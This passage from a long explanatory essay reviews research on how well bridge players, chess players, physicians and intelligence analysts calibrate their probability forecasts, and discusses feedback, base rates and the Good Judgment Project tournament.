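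The Warsaw study also tested whether players' forecasts favoured their own side. The declarer and dummy both want the contract to succeed, but the dummy can't affect the play. If both had been equally hopeful, and more so than defenders, the cause would have been optimism about the result; if only declarers had been hopeful, it would have been confidence in their own play. All three gave very similar forecasts, contrary to what Keren had found among amateurs. Krawczyk and Wilamowski suggest that players may protect themselves against disappointment by not rating their own side's chances too highly. The Warsaw result comes from more players, but it does not explain why Keren's amateurs behaved differently.

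Krawczyk and Wilamowski single out only one factor as significant, the number of tricks taken beyond the contract, which they use as a measure of how easy the contract was. But that number is known only after the play and is negative whenever the contract fails, so it is bound to correlate with forecasting error. Their tables also show that men's forecasts were about six points less optimistic than women's, relative to the results, when every forecast counts as a separate observation. When each player's forecasts are averaged first, the difference shrinks and is no longer significant.

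### Predicting one's own results

The result of a single contract depends partly on luck, so a player who was wrong can blame the cards. The result of a whole session gives clearer feedback. In duplicate bridge, the form that clubs play, several tables play the same deals and each pair is scored against others who held the same cards, which removes most of the luck of the deal.

Simons (2013), in *Unskilled and optimistic*, followed competitive players at a local duplicate bridge club for two months. They predicted their results before each session and learned their actual results afterwards. Simons wanted to explain the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that less skilled people overestimate their abilities more than skilled people do. The usual explanation is that poor performers don't know enough to see how poor they are. If that fully explained the effect, it should disappear among people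 who know how their skill compares with others'.

The players knew their relative skill and remembered their past results without bias. They still predicted better results than they got, especially the weaker players, and accurate feedback after every session did not eliminate this overconfidence. Simons concluded that the error might come from optimism about the next session rather than ignorance about earlier ones. A player can know that their usual result is below average and still expect to do better this time.

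Unlike Keren, Simons asked players to predict a result rather than give its probability, so the study shows a consistent bias but doesn't provide a calibration curve. Predicting a session's result also requires players to judge themselves, their partners and the rest of the field, whereas judging a contract depends mainly on knowledge of cards and bidding.

*Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* reports the same bias in a much larger sample, a survey and replication with 3,388 chess players from 22 countries who had played in tournaments for an average of 18.8 years. Each had an official rating that rises and falls with their results. On average, they claimed to be 89 points better than their rating. A player who really was that much better would expect to score about 62% against an opponent with the same official rating. A year later,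 only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the level they claimed, which suggests that most were not simply improving faster than their ratings. The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves most, and the top-rated players were calibrated.

Regular play with quick and accurate feedback is not enough to make people well calibrated. Keren's amateurs and the Warsaw players could see the result of every contract, and Simons's players learned the result of every session, but all three groups remained overconfident. Keren's experts did much better, perhaps because they had learned more from their experience or because people with good judgment are more likely to become experts. In explaining the result, Keren emphasised how closely one deal is related to the next, but comparing two groups at one time cannot show which explanation is correct.

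Skill at judging contracts probably does not carry over to judging one's own performance, which requires setting aside hopes that have little to do with the cards. The evidence is indirect, because Keren's experts did not predict their session results and Simons's players did not give probabilities for contracts. The top chess players were calibrated about themselves, so hope does not always bias self-assessment. A direct test would ask the same bridge players for both kinds of forecast, over enough deals and sessions to compare the two for each player.

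## Physicians: probabilities of disease and survival

A doctor who sees a patient with a cough and a fever has to judge how likely pneumonia is before ordering an X-ray or prescribing antibiotics. Doctors make such judgments many times a day, but unlike bridge players, they often don't learn whether they were right. Some researchers have compared doctors' estimates for their own patients with what happened to those patients. Others have given doctors written cases, called vignettes, for which the researchers already have an answer.

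### Pneumonia before the X-ray

The classic study of real patients is Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead's *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, first published in 1981. Doctors at an outpatient clinic estimated the probability that patients with a cough had pneumonia. They did this before anyone had seen an X-ray, so the X-ray could not influence their estimates. The design was also strong because the doctors were treating these patients, so they could question and examine them as usual, and a mistake would have had real consequences.

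The doctors overestimated the chance of pneumonia, but they were sensitive to how much the presence or absence of each symptom should change it, and they appeared to use base rates correctly. So they could distinguish patients more likely to have pneumonia from those less likely to have it, but their estimates were poorly calibrated.

Later surveys found that doctors also tended to overestimate the probability of pneumonia. In *Clinical factors, C-reactive protein point of care test and chest X-ray* (2019), two-thirds of general practitioners expected more than 20% of the chest X-rays they ordered to show signs of pneumonia, while studies in general practice had found such signs in 5 to 13%. When 256 primary care doctors in the United States and Switzerland judged vignettes of patients with a cough, 75% gave a higher probability of pneumonia than a statistical model built from real patients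 did.

### Confidence on easy and hard cases

An online experiment with 118 American general internists tested whether doctors know when a case is difficult. Each doctor worked through four vignettes, two easier and two harder. Each vignette had four stages, which revealed the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and finally the decisive test. After each stage, the doctors listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

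The doctors diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence was 7.2 out of 10 for the easier cases and 6.4 for the harder ones. If 6.4 means something like 64%, they were overconfident by nearly sixty percentage points on the harder cases. But a rating out of ten is not quite a probability, and a doctor who reasons sensibly from ordinary patients will look overconfident on cases that researchers chose for their difficulty. The doctors asked for more reference materials on the harder cases, so they seem to have noticed the difficulty even though their confidence was only slightly lower. The more confident they were, the fewer extra tests they requested, which is a reason to worry about misplaced confidence.

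*Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, reviews 77 studies of diagnostic confidence. Only 33 of them analysed calibration, and these offered little evidence that clinicians were well calibrated. Some found overconfidence and others underconfidence. Clinicians became more confident when they received extra information about a patient, even if it had no diagnostic value. Over half of the 77 studies used written vignettes, which may not reflect how doctors behave on a ward.

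### Before and after a test

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, studied at which step doctors go wrong in estimating the probability of disease. They asked 553 American primary care practitioners, mostly doctors, for estimates in four vignettes before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel worked out the correct ranges from published research. The table gives the median answer, with the panel's range in brackets.

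| Disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise stress test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

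Every median estimate is too high. Morgan and colleagues used the likelihood ratio, the number by which a test result should multiply the odds of disease, to separate errors in the starting estimate from errors in interpreting the test. A positive chest X-ray multiplies the odds of pneumonia by about 2.6, so a doctor who starts at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, should arrive at odds of about 10 to 1, or 91%. The median answer was 95%. A negative X-ray cuts the odds to a third, which takes 80% down to 57%, and the median answer was 50%. The doctors therefore adjusted their estimates by about the right amount after the X-ray, and nearly all of their error came from the initial 80%.

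The doctors misinterpreted some other test results. A positive stress test should multiply the odds of disease by 2.0 to 2.7, which would raise their starting estimate of 10% to about 20%, but they said 70%. A negative mammogram should cut the odds of breast cancer to a quarter or less, but their median estimate was 5% both before and after the test.

One question described a hypothetical disease that affects one person in 1,000, and a test that catches every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, one sick person and about 50 healthy ones will test positive, so the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is about 2%. The median answer was 95%.

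This study measures doctors against a panel's reading of the literature rather than against outcomes. Many respondents were trainees or worked in teaching hospitals, where patients tend to be sicker, so their 80% estimate for pneumonia may partly reflect the patients they usually see. That could hardly explain the cancer estimates. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (2024), 414 family doctors in Istanbul put the chance of cervical cancer before a test at 5%, compared with 0.01% in the research. The difference would barely change a Brier score, but the doctors' figure is 500 times the research figure. Some doctors may have used 5% simply to mean "unlikely".

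### How long dying patients live

In 1996 five hospice programmes in Chicago told researchers about every patient they admitted over 130 days. For *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, Christakis and Lamont (2000) telephoned the referring doctors and asked for their best guess of how long each patient would live. The doctors were talking to researchers, so they had no need to comfort anyone. The researchers then compared 468 predictions by 343 doctors with the dates of death.

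A prediction counted as accurate if the patient lived between 0.67 and 1.33 times as long as the doctor had said. By that standard, 20% of predictions were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic. On average, predicted survival was 5.3 times actual survival. Patients who died very quickly weigh heavily in that average, since predicting 30 days for a patient who lives two days is a fifteenfold error. According to *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (2016), the median prediction in Chicago was 77 days and the median survival was 24, a ratio of about three. It also lists thirteen comparisons in which clinicians overestimated survival and five in which they underestimated it.

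Even a very well-informed doctor would not score much above 20%. *Disarming the guarded prognosis* (Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues, 2005) reports that the survival of patients newly referred to cancer specialists in Sydney roughly followed an exponential curve, in which half of the remaining patients die in each successive period of the same length. On such a curve, a doctor who knew every patient's true median survival would meet the Chicago standard for only 23% of patients. The other predictions would split almost evenly, with 37% too optimistic and 40% too pessimistic. The Chicago doctors' main failing was that their errors were mostly in one direction.

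The oncologists in Stockler and colleagues' study did not have this bias. For each of 102 patients with incurable cancer, they estimated the survival times that 90%, 50% and 10% of similar patients would reach. Of these patients, 10% died before the first time, 50% lived at least as long as the second, and 17% outlived the third. But only 29% of the middle estimates were within a third of actual survival. The oncologists were well calibrated but imprecise, and the disease may not allow more precise estimates. They gave estimates for only half of the eligible patients, though, and may have skipped the difficult ones.

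*The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (Stone, Chu and colleagues, 2022), the largest study of this kind, covered 1,833 patients with advanced cancer in England and Wales. An estimated 431 doctors gave explicit probabilities that each patient would still be alive after various numbers of days. The last column below shows the skill score used earlier for rain forecasts, calculated from the published Brier scores.

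| Days ahead | Doctors' average probability of survival | Patients who survived | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 83.2% | 86.3% | 0.070 | 41% |
| 15 | 73.1% | 75.0% | 0.129 | 31% |
| 30 | 58.2% | 60.3% | 0.169 | 29% |
| 60 | 43.1% | 43.2% | 0.183 | 25% |

(Stone and colleagues' own index of accuracy runs much higher, at 0.72 for 30 days. That figure matches a comparison with someone who gives every patient no chance of surviving, rather than with someone who states the base rate.)

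The averages are very close to the outcomes, without the systematic optimism seen in Chicago. The doctors may still have been miscalibrated at some levels, since errors at high and low probabilities could cancel out. Doctors and nurses in the same study also jointly predicted whether each patient would live for days, weeks or months, and these predictions did look optimistic. They put 188 patients in the "days" group, but 405 died within that time.

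Much of that gap may come from the form of the question. Suppose ten patients each have a 30% chance of dying within a fortnight. A well-calibrated doctor will put none of them in the "days" group, because each is more likely to live longer, but about three will die in that time. This cannot fully explain the Chicago result, where the typical prediction was three times too long. The Chicago forecasts also came from referring doctors, many of them generalists, while most of the British doctors specialised in palliative care.

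### Surgery and intensive care

Surgeons tend to err the other way. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies of surgeons' unaided predictions, covering 33,657 patients. In five of the six studies that allow the comparison, surgeons overestimated the risk of death around the time of the operation, by factors of 1.5 to 2.2. They still ranked patients well, with C-statistics between 0.70 and 0.90. The C-statistic is the probability that a patient who died had received a higher risk estimate than a patient who survived, and 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

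Part of the surgeons' error may come from how the question was worded. In one study, surgeons estimated the risk of death for 5,099 heart patients but were not told what period the estimate should cover. Their average estimate was 1.64 times the death rate at 30 days, 0.76 times the rate at one year and 0.29 times the rate at five years. They may have been thinking of a period between a month and a year.

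Intensive care doctors can rank patients by risk better than a scoring system does and still give poor probabilities. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (Sinuff, Adhikari and colleagues, 2006) pooled seven studies in which doctors predicted deaths in the first 24 hours after admission. The doctors scored 0.85 on a measure like the C-statistic, and the standard scoring systems scored 0.63. *Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients* (2023) followed 961 patients on ventilators at five European centres. Senior doctors had a C-statistic of 0.75, but staff overestimated the chance of death among high-risk patients by about twenty percentage points.

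Results vary with the form of the question here too. Cox, Onrust and colleagues (2021), in *The simple observational critical care studies*, asked doctors at a Dutch hospital to predict, yes or no, within three hours of admission, whether each patient would leave hospital alive. The doctors predicted that 17% of patients would die, and 22% of all patients died. As with the British "days" group, yes-or-no answers will undercount deaths wherever many patients have a moderate risk of dying.

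In the newest study, *Multidisciplinary prognostic accuracy in severe frailty* (2026), hospital staff were too pessimistic. They jointly expected about 58% of a group of very frail older patients to die within three months, and 40% did. The group was small, with 47 deaths, but the result makes it harder to describe doctors as simply optimistic or pessimistic about survival.

### Why practice does not correct the numbers

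Experience often does little to improve doctors' estimates. In Morgan and colleagues' study, senior doctors had a median of 11 years in practice and trainees 1.5, but their starting estimates for pneumonia were similar, at 85% and 80%. *Accuracy of physician and nurse predictions for 28-day prognosis in ICU* (2023) found that doctors correctly predicted the outcomes of sicker patients 76 to 79% of the time, whatever their seniority. But in Chicago the most experienced quarter of doctors made the fewest errors, and *Nurses and Physicians in a Medical Admission Unit Can Accurately Predict Mortality* (2014) found acceptable calibration among doctors with at least five years' experience but not among less experienced doctors. In a study of 56 paediatricians, probabilities for chest X-ray results improved with training, but those for throat cultures did not.

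The simplest obstacle is that doctors often don't find out what was wrong with the patient. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has an 80% chance of pneumonia, prescribes antibiotics and sends the patient home. The patient recovers, as most would have with or without pneumonia, and the doctor doesn't learn whether 80% was a good estimate. In Morgan and colleagues' survey, 72.5% of respondents would have given antibiotics even after a negative X-ray, so a result that ought to count against the diagnosis would often lead to the same prescription and the same recovery. Aiyer and colleagues point out that clinicians who hear nothing may carry on as if they had heard good news. Twenty of the studies they reviewed did not measure accuracy, mostly because no one could establish the right answer.

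Even when the outcome is known, treatment may have changed it. If a doctor correctly judges that certain patients have a 60% chance of dying on an ordinary ward, and so sends them to intensive care, their chance of dying might fall to 30%. If three in ten then die, the doctor will appear to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two, even though the forecast was correct for ordinary ward care. Conversely, if a doctor wrongly thinks a patient is almost certain to die and therefore stops treatment, the patient's death will seem to confirm the forecast.

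Doctors act on their forecasts. In *ICU physicians' and internists' survival predictions for patients evaluated for admission* (2018), doctors estimated each of 201 patients' probability of survival with intensive care and on the ward. Patients whom doctors expected to benefit more from intensive care were more likely to receive it, and 140 of the 201 did. Each patient's outcome could test only the estimate for the care that patient received, so the doctors' most useful estimate, the difference that intensive care makes, can't be checked for individual patients. Comparing survival between the two groups wouldn't isolate that difference either, because the patients who stayed on the ward differed from those who moved. That would require a trial that randomly assigned similar patients to intensive care or the ward, which would usually be unethical.

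The effect also makes the measured errors hard to interpret. The ventilated patients whose risk the staff overestimated were receiving intensive treatment, so a doctor who estimated their chances without it would look too pessimistic. But if some patients died because staff had given up on them, the true overestimate was larger than twenty points.

Most doctors also don't state a probability. One of Morgan and colleagues' respondents objected that estimating the probability of disease "isn't how you do medicine". Earlier research they cite found that doctors begin by recognising patterns and only about 10% go on to reason with probabilities. A doctor who thought "probably pneumonia" can remember having been right whatever the X-ray showed, but one who wrote down 80% for a hundred patients could check whether about 80 of them had pneumonia.

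Finally, underestimating a risk can have worse consequences than overestimating it. A missed pneumonia can kill a patient and lead to a lawsuit, while a needless course of antibiotics usually passes unnoticed. This gives doctors a reason to state a higher probability than they believe. Bad outcomes can also distort what doctors believe, because doctors remember them. Yang and colleagues suggest that surgeons may recall a patient who died more readily than the many who recovered uneventfully.

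Christakis and Lamont found that doctors who had known a dying patient longer made more errors in predicting survival. Each extra year of acquaintance raised the odds of a forecast that was too pessimistic by 12%, which doesn't fit well with the popular explanation that doctors are optimistic about dying patients because they are attached to them.

When doctors do get feedback, their estimates can improve quickly. In *Interpretation of results of PCR and B-D-glucan* (2024), 25 intensive care doctors overestimated how common a rare pneumonia was among their patients by a median of 16 percentage points. The five who were experts on the disease overestimated it too. After the doctors saw the data, the overestimate fell to 2 points, but the researchers asked again soon afterward, so the improvement may not last. In a study that Yang and colleagues describe, surgeons predicted complications for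 one group of patients, learned the outcomes, and then predicted them for another group. Their C-statistic rose from 0.78 to 0.90, which shows better discrimination but not necessarily better calibration.

### Do the probabilities express decisions?

A defender of the doctors could say that a doctor who gives a patient an 80% chance of pneumonia means "I would treat this patient", not that 80% of such patients have it. Treating is often right even when the chance is only 30%, so the overestimates would reflect good medicine and a loose use of numbers. Morgan and colleagues allow for something like this, noting that doctors' initial estimates were especially inflated for pneumonia and urinary infection, and that doctors often rightly give antibiotics when an infection is only moderately likely.

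The pneumonia clinic provides some evidence on whether doctors inflate probabilities to justify treatment, because its researchers had the doctors' decisions as well as their probabilities. Christensen-Szalanski's *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* reports that most of the doctors seemed to have a cutoff, and acted as though the patient had pneumonia only when the probability was above it. The cutoffs differed a good deal between doctors. A doctor with a low cutoff has no need to inflate the probability to justify treatment, so the doctors look more like people who form a belief and then apply a rule to it. This doesn't settle the matter, because a doctor who decided first and then picked a number to match would also seem to have a cutoff.

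Other results fit the reply poorly. The question about a disease affecting one person in 1,000 involved no patient to treat, so the median answer of 95% was an arithmetic error. In the pneumonia vignette, a negative X-ray lowered the median probability from 80% to 50%, but most doctors would still have prescribed antibiotics, so their estimates did not simply reflect their decisions. The doctors who lowered their estimates of the rare pneumonia after seeing data had learned how common it was, but nothing new about the harm of missing it. Ignorance of base rates probably explains more of the overestimates than caution does, although caution may well add to them.

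Researchers could test whether doctors' probabilities reflect beliefs or decisions by giving doctors the same vignette with different consequences. In one version the treatment would be harmless and a missed case fatal, and in the other the treatment would be dangerous and the disease mild. A doctor reporting a belief should give the same probability in both. Clinic records could provide a second test, if every patient had an X-ray whatever the doctor thought. If the estimates reflect decisions, the doctors quickest to treat should overestimate the most. If they reflect beliefs, doctors' readiness to treat should have little to do with the size of their errors.

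## Intelligence analysts and geopolitical forecasters

Intelligence analysts tell governments what other countries and armed groups are likely to do. Their forecasts are easier to score than a doctor's in one respect, because ministers and officials make the decisions, not the analysts. They are harder to score in other respects, because most analysts write "likely" or "could" instead of a number, they often describe events vaguely, and few agencies check what happened. The most detailed record comes from a Canadian unit whose director had his analysts attach numbers to their words.

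### A unit that wrote its numbers down

Alan Barnes ran the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, part of the office that serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. He gave his analysts a fixed set of terms for probabilities, such as "very unlikely" for 10% and "almost certain" for 90%. The numbers stayed in the internal versions of reports, and readers saw only the words. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. In the magazine Policy Options, the psychologist David Mandel recalls offering to do the statistics for Barnes, who was already tracking outcomes when they met.

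Mandel and Barnes found 3,881 judgments in the division's reports from March 2005 to December 2011. About 40% were explanations of events or conditional forecasts ("if X happens, then Y is likely"). Analysts had given a numerical probability for 1,943 of the other 2,315, and 1,562 of those were clear enough to check later whether the event had happened. After a few more exclusions, 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts remained.

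Of these forecasts, 94% were on the right side of 50%, and the Brier score was 0.074. The outcome variance happens to match that of the invented rain forecaster in the first section, so the two records can be compared part by part.

| | Invented rain forecaster | Canadian analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome variance | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Discrimination (higher is better) | 0.0625 | 0.182 |
| Calibration penalty (lower is better) | 0.0075 | 0.016 |
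| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.074 |

The analysts' strength was discrimination, which reached 76% of the maximum possible. Their calibration was good but not exceptional, as their probabilities typically differed from the observed frequencies by about 13 percentage points. They would get 69% on the skill score used earlier for rain, compared with 47% for the National Weather Service's next-day winter forecasts. Senior analysts discriminated somewhat better than junior ones, with C-statistics of 0.95 and 0.91.

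### Too timid, and more so on hard questions

The analysts' main calibration error was underconfidence, by 7.6 percentage points on average. The median gap was 10.6 points for forecasts that experts rated harder and 4.4 points for easier ones. It was 7.1 points for the forecasts that mattered more to policy and 4.4 for the others. Laboratory studies usually find the opposite, with people most overconfident on hard questions. The analysts gave few probabilities between 40% and 60%, so they weren't simply staying near the middle of the scale.

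Mandel and Barnes think the analysts were following a professional norm of caution, which would be strongest where a mistake would be most embarrassing. That is plausible, but difficulty and importance together account for only about an eighth of the variation in underconfidence. The scale may also have contributed to the underconfidence. A 90% forecast can be underconfident by at most 10 points, while a 60% forecast can be underconfident by up to 40. If analysts chose less extreme probabilities for harder questions and were still nearly always right, they would look more underconfident on those questions without having been any more cautious. The scale also had no step between 90% and 100%, so an analyst who was 97% sure had to understate or overstate their confidence.

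A steady bias is easy to correct. Mandel and Barnes used the formula

t = f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a),

where f is the stated probability, t is the corrected one and a controls the strength of the correction. With a = 1 nothing changes, and with a above 1 every forecast except 50% moves away from the middle. They tried values from 1 to 3 and got the best calibration at a = 2.2. For a 75% forecast,

t = 0.75^2.2 / (0.75^2.2 + 0.25^2.2) = 0.531 / (0.531 + 0.047) = 0.92.

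The formula raises the odds to the power a, so odds of 3 to 1 become about 11 to 1, and a 25% forecast falls to 8%.

The correction cut the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 12.7 points to 4.2. It doesn't change how well the forecasts separate events from non-events, so the Brier score would fall only from 0.074 to about 0.060. The unit had no word for 92%, so Mandel and Barnes also tried rounding each corrected forecast to the nearest step on the unit's scale. That turned 60% into 75%, 75% into 90% and 90% into 100%, and worked almost as well. But it replaces "almost certain" with certainty. The Brier score penalizes this only slightly, while the logarithmic score would be infinitely bad the first time such a forecast failed.

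Mandel and Barnes chose the value 2.2 using the same forecasts on which they tested it, so a later set of questions might need another value. They advise other agencies to study their own records before adopting the correction. It would make an overconfident agency's forecasts even more overconfident. Also, readers who had already learned to adjust for the unit's underconfidence would be correcting forecasts that had already been corrected.

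### Checking the result

The analysts' record leaves out the forecasts that were hardest to score. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, and another 372 forecasts used words like "could" or "might" instead of a number. When Mandel and Barnes included the ambiguous cases, scoring each outcome as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 depending on which way the evidence leaned, the Brier score rose to 0.090. When they instead included the vague forecasts and treated each as 50%, it rose to 0.097. A harsher test would give all 753 of these forecasts 0.25, the score of someone who always says 50%. That would raise the overall score to about 0.13, still far better than guessing. The exclusions could matter more for calibration, because an analyst who words the doubtful cases vaguely keeps them out of the calibration curve.

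Two experts from outside the division judged whether the events had happened. They coded separate sets of forecasts, apart from 50 that both coded, and agreed on 90% of those. Their 10% disagreement rate was slightly higher than the share of forecasts that put the analysts on the wrong side of 50%, although some of the disagreements may have concerned ambiguous cases that the main analysis left out. Random coding errors would have made good forecasts look worse. Errors would have made the analysts look better only if the coders tended to judge outcomes in the forecasts' favour.

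The most serious objection is that the questions were easy. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, point out that more than half of the forecasts had Brier scores of 0 or 0.01, which requires a probability of at least 90% on the correct outcome, and that 59% of the forecasts looked less than six months ahead and 96% less than a year. Experts had rated 55% of the questions as "harder", but they did so when they could already know the outcomes, and nobody had said what the questions were harder than. A rater might call a question about a fatal clash between China and Japan easy because no clash occurred, even if the two countries had come close to one.

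Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, tested this objection on a larger set of 3,622 forecasts. They could translate the wording of 2,013 into probabilities, and again found very good calibration and discrimination, with underconfidence. Key judgments, the headline conclusions of reports, did as well as the other forecasts, though they should have done worse if easy topics explained the analysts' skill. Forecasts at or beyond 5% and 95%, where the analysts evidently thought the question was easy, discriminated less well than the others, though by the same reasoning they should have discriminated best. The analysts did much better than various guessing strategies even when Mandel and Barnes gave a 50% probability to all 1,609 forecasts that they couldn't translate.

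These tests show that the easiest questions didn't produce the good record. But they compare forecasts within one organisation, so they can't show whether the unit's questions as a whole were easier than other people's.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this Canadian research. The forecasts were accurate but underconfident, whether or not the analysts had assigned numbers. But accuracy fell substantially when readers had to interpret the probability words themselves. So an intelligence unit can be well calibrated on its internal scale and still leave its readers with poorly calibrated beliefs.

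American evidence is thinner and more mixed. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) had readers infer probabilities from the wording of ten reports, two declassified national estimates and the rest from commercial publishers. Experts who had not seen the forecasts then judged what had happened. Of the 34 events forecast at about 80%, 28 occurred, but only 7 of the 15 forecast at 60% did. Lehner and colleagues had expected analysts to have an illusion of accuracy, but found the forecasts reasonably calibrated and slightly overconfident.

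Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, studied 41 high-quality US government reports. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, describes the reports' 99 forecasts as overconfident in some areas, underconfident in others and poorly calibrated overall. He also describes Nicholas Miller's study of 199 official American judgments on nuclear proliferation, which were quite overconfident at first and improved over time. So the Canadian unit's underconfidence is not typical of all analysts.

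### The conditions the analysts worked under

The unit tied each term to a number, so an analyst who wrote "almost certain" knew it meant nine times in ten. One analyst drafted each forecast, and a manager had the final say. Other experts and officials usually commented on drafts. The recorded probabilities therefore reflect the organisation's considered view more than one person's hunch.

The analysts also had no decision of their own to defend, unlike a doctor who has already prescribed antibiotics. They did have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers in government. Mandel and Barnes suspect that this made them careful, and cite an experiment in which people who had to justify their predictions were less overconfident.

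The unit did not, however, give its analysts the systematic scores that make the weather forecasters' case so clear. Barnes tracked outcomes as a form of quality control, and analysts who followed a region for years must have seen many of their forecasts come true or fail. But an analyst whose 75% forecasts came true 90% of the time would notice being usually right and, without a calibration curve, would have no reason to change the number. That would explain why people who could tell likely events from unlikely ones so well kept erring in the same direction. The study had no comparison group, though, so it can't separate the effects of the numbers, the reviews, the analysts' expertise and the choice of questions.

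### Why most agencies keep no score

American officials were complaining about vague probabilities half a century ago. In 1973, Andrew Marshall of the National Security Council staff told the heads of the intelligence agencies that their ways of conveying uncertainty were unsatisfactory, according to an article in the CIA's journal. The Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with numerical probabilities in 1976. Yet few agencies routinely use numerical probabilities, and even fewer check their accuracy.

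Practical obstacles explain part of this. Checking takes time, and nobody can score a forecast that an event "could" happen. Analysts also resist numbers. Dhami (2018) reports in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* that Barnes found Canadian analysts worried that numbers were hard to work out and might mislead readers. Mandel and Barnes add that agencies may be nervous about what scoring their forecasts would reveal.

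Lehner and colleagues collected objections from American analysts. Some said nobody can know for certain what happened, even afterwards. Others said a report should give policymakers understanding and options, and that accuracy comes second. A third group raised the paradox of warning, in which a government acts on a good forecast and prevents the event, making the forecast look wrong.

The paradox of warning is the strongest of these objections, since doctors' forecasts face the same difficulty. Lehner and colleagues answer that researchers could measure the effect by comparing the accuracy of forecasts that clearly influenced events, forecasts that may have, and forecasts that could not have. They also argue that scoring wouldn't punish early warnings, because a warning that an attack has a small chance of happening is well calibrated if most such attacks don't happen. More broadly, they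 say that analysts who never check their record can't learn much from experience, because people remember their forecasts as better than they were.

An agency that doesn't score its forecasts hears mostly about its conspicuous failures. Tetlock and Mellers argue that political blame for the last failure pushes agencies towards the opposite error, so they raise the alarm more readily after missing an attack and less readily after a false alarm.

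Criticism of missed attacks and false alarms can change when analysts issue warnings without improving their judgment, as an invented example shows. An agency correctly gives 50 possible attacks a 10% chance and 50 others a 40% chance, so 5 of the first group and 20 of the second happen. If it warns only above 50%, it issues no warnings and misses all 25 attacks. After the outcry it lowers the threshold to 30%, which catches 20 of the 25 attacks but produces 30 false alarms. Criticism of the false alarms then pushes the threshold back up, and the analysts are no better at telling real threats from false ones. The American agencies' failure to foresee the attacks of September 2001, followed by their overstated case on Iraqi weapons in 2002, fits this account, though one such sequence can't prove it.

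### Political experts and the forecasting tournament

Philip Tetlock, one of the two psychologists who questioned the Canadian result, had earlier found much worse calibration among political experts. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected their forecasts of political events, often for five years ahead or more. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that these experts were overconfident by 12 percentage points on average. Their overconfidence was over 20 points on long-term questions in their own field and about 3 points on short-term questions outside it. Experts who forecast outside their field were no less accurate than the specialists. The best forecasters were those Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory. But even their forecasts explained only about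 20% of the variation in outcomes, and simple statistical models did better.

Tetlock's experts worked under almost the opposite conditions to the Canadian analysts. They answered anonymously, had no training in probability and received no prompt feedback. Memory would have been a poor substitute for feedback, because Tetlock found that experts later recalled their forecasts as 10 to 15 points closer to what happened than they had been. Tetlock and Mellers say performance was worst on long-range questions and among experts with strong theoretical commitments who didn't feel accountable. The questions also differed between the two studies, so comparing the studies can't show how much each condition mattered.

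In 2011 IARPA, the agency that funds research for US intelligence, began a tournament in which five university teams competed to forecast world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, was so far ahead after two years that IARPA stopped funding the other four. Its volunteers answered questions such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. IARPA tried to avoid questions whose answer was more than 90% certain, and most questions resolved within a year.

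Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers over three years. On average the volunteers were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by 2.1 points. The figure in the paper's summary is 3%. The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without about an hour of probability training.

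| | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| In a team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training mainly lowered forecasters' confidence, and teamwork mainly made them more accurate. The training taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, use statistical models and watch for overconfidence. Its effect lasted the whole forecasting year. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found that training and teamwork also improved discrimination, so the forecasters had learned to do more than lower their confidence.

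Extreme forecasts remained a weak point. Events the volunteers called certain happened only 84% of the time, less often than events they rated at 95%, which happened 90% of the time. The worst of these forecasts were made soon after a question opened, and the volunteers often failed to update them.

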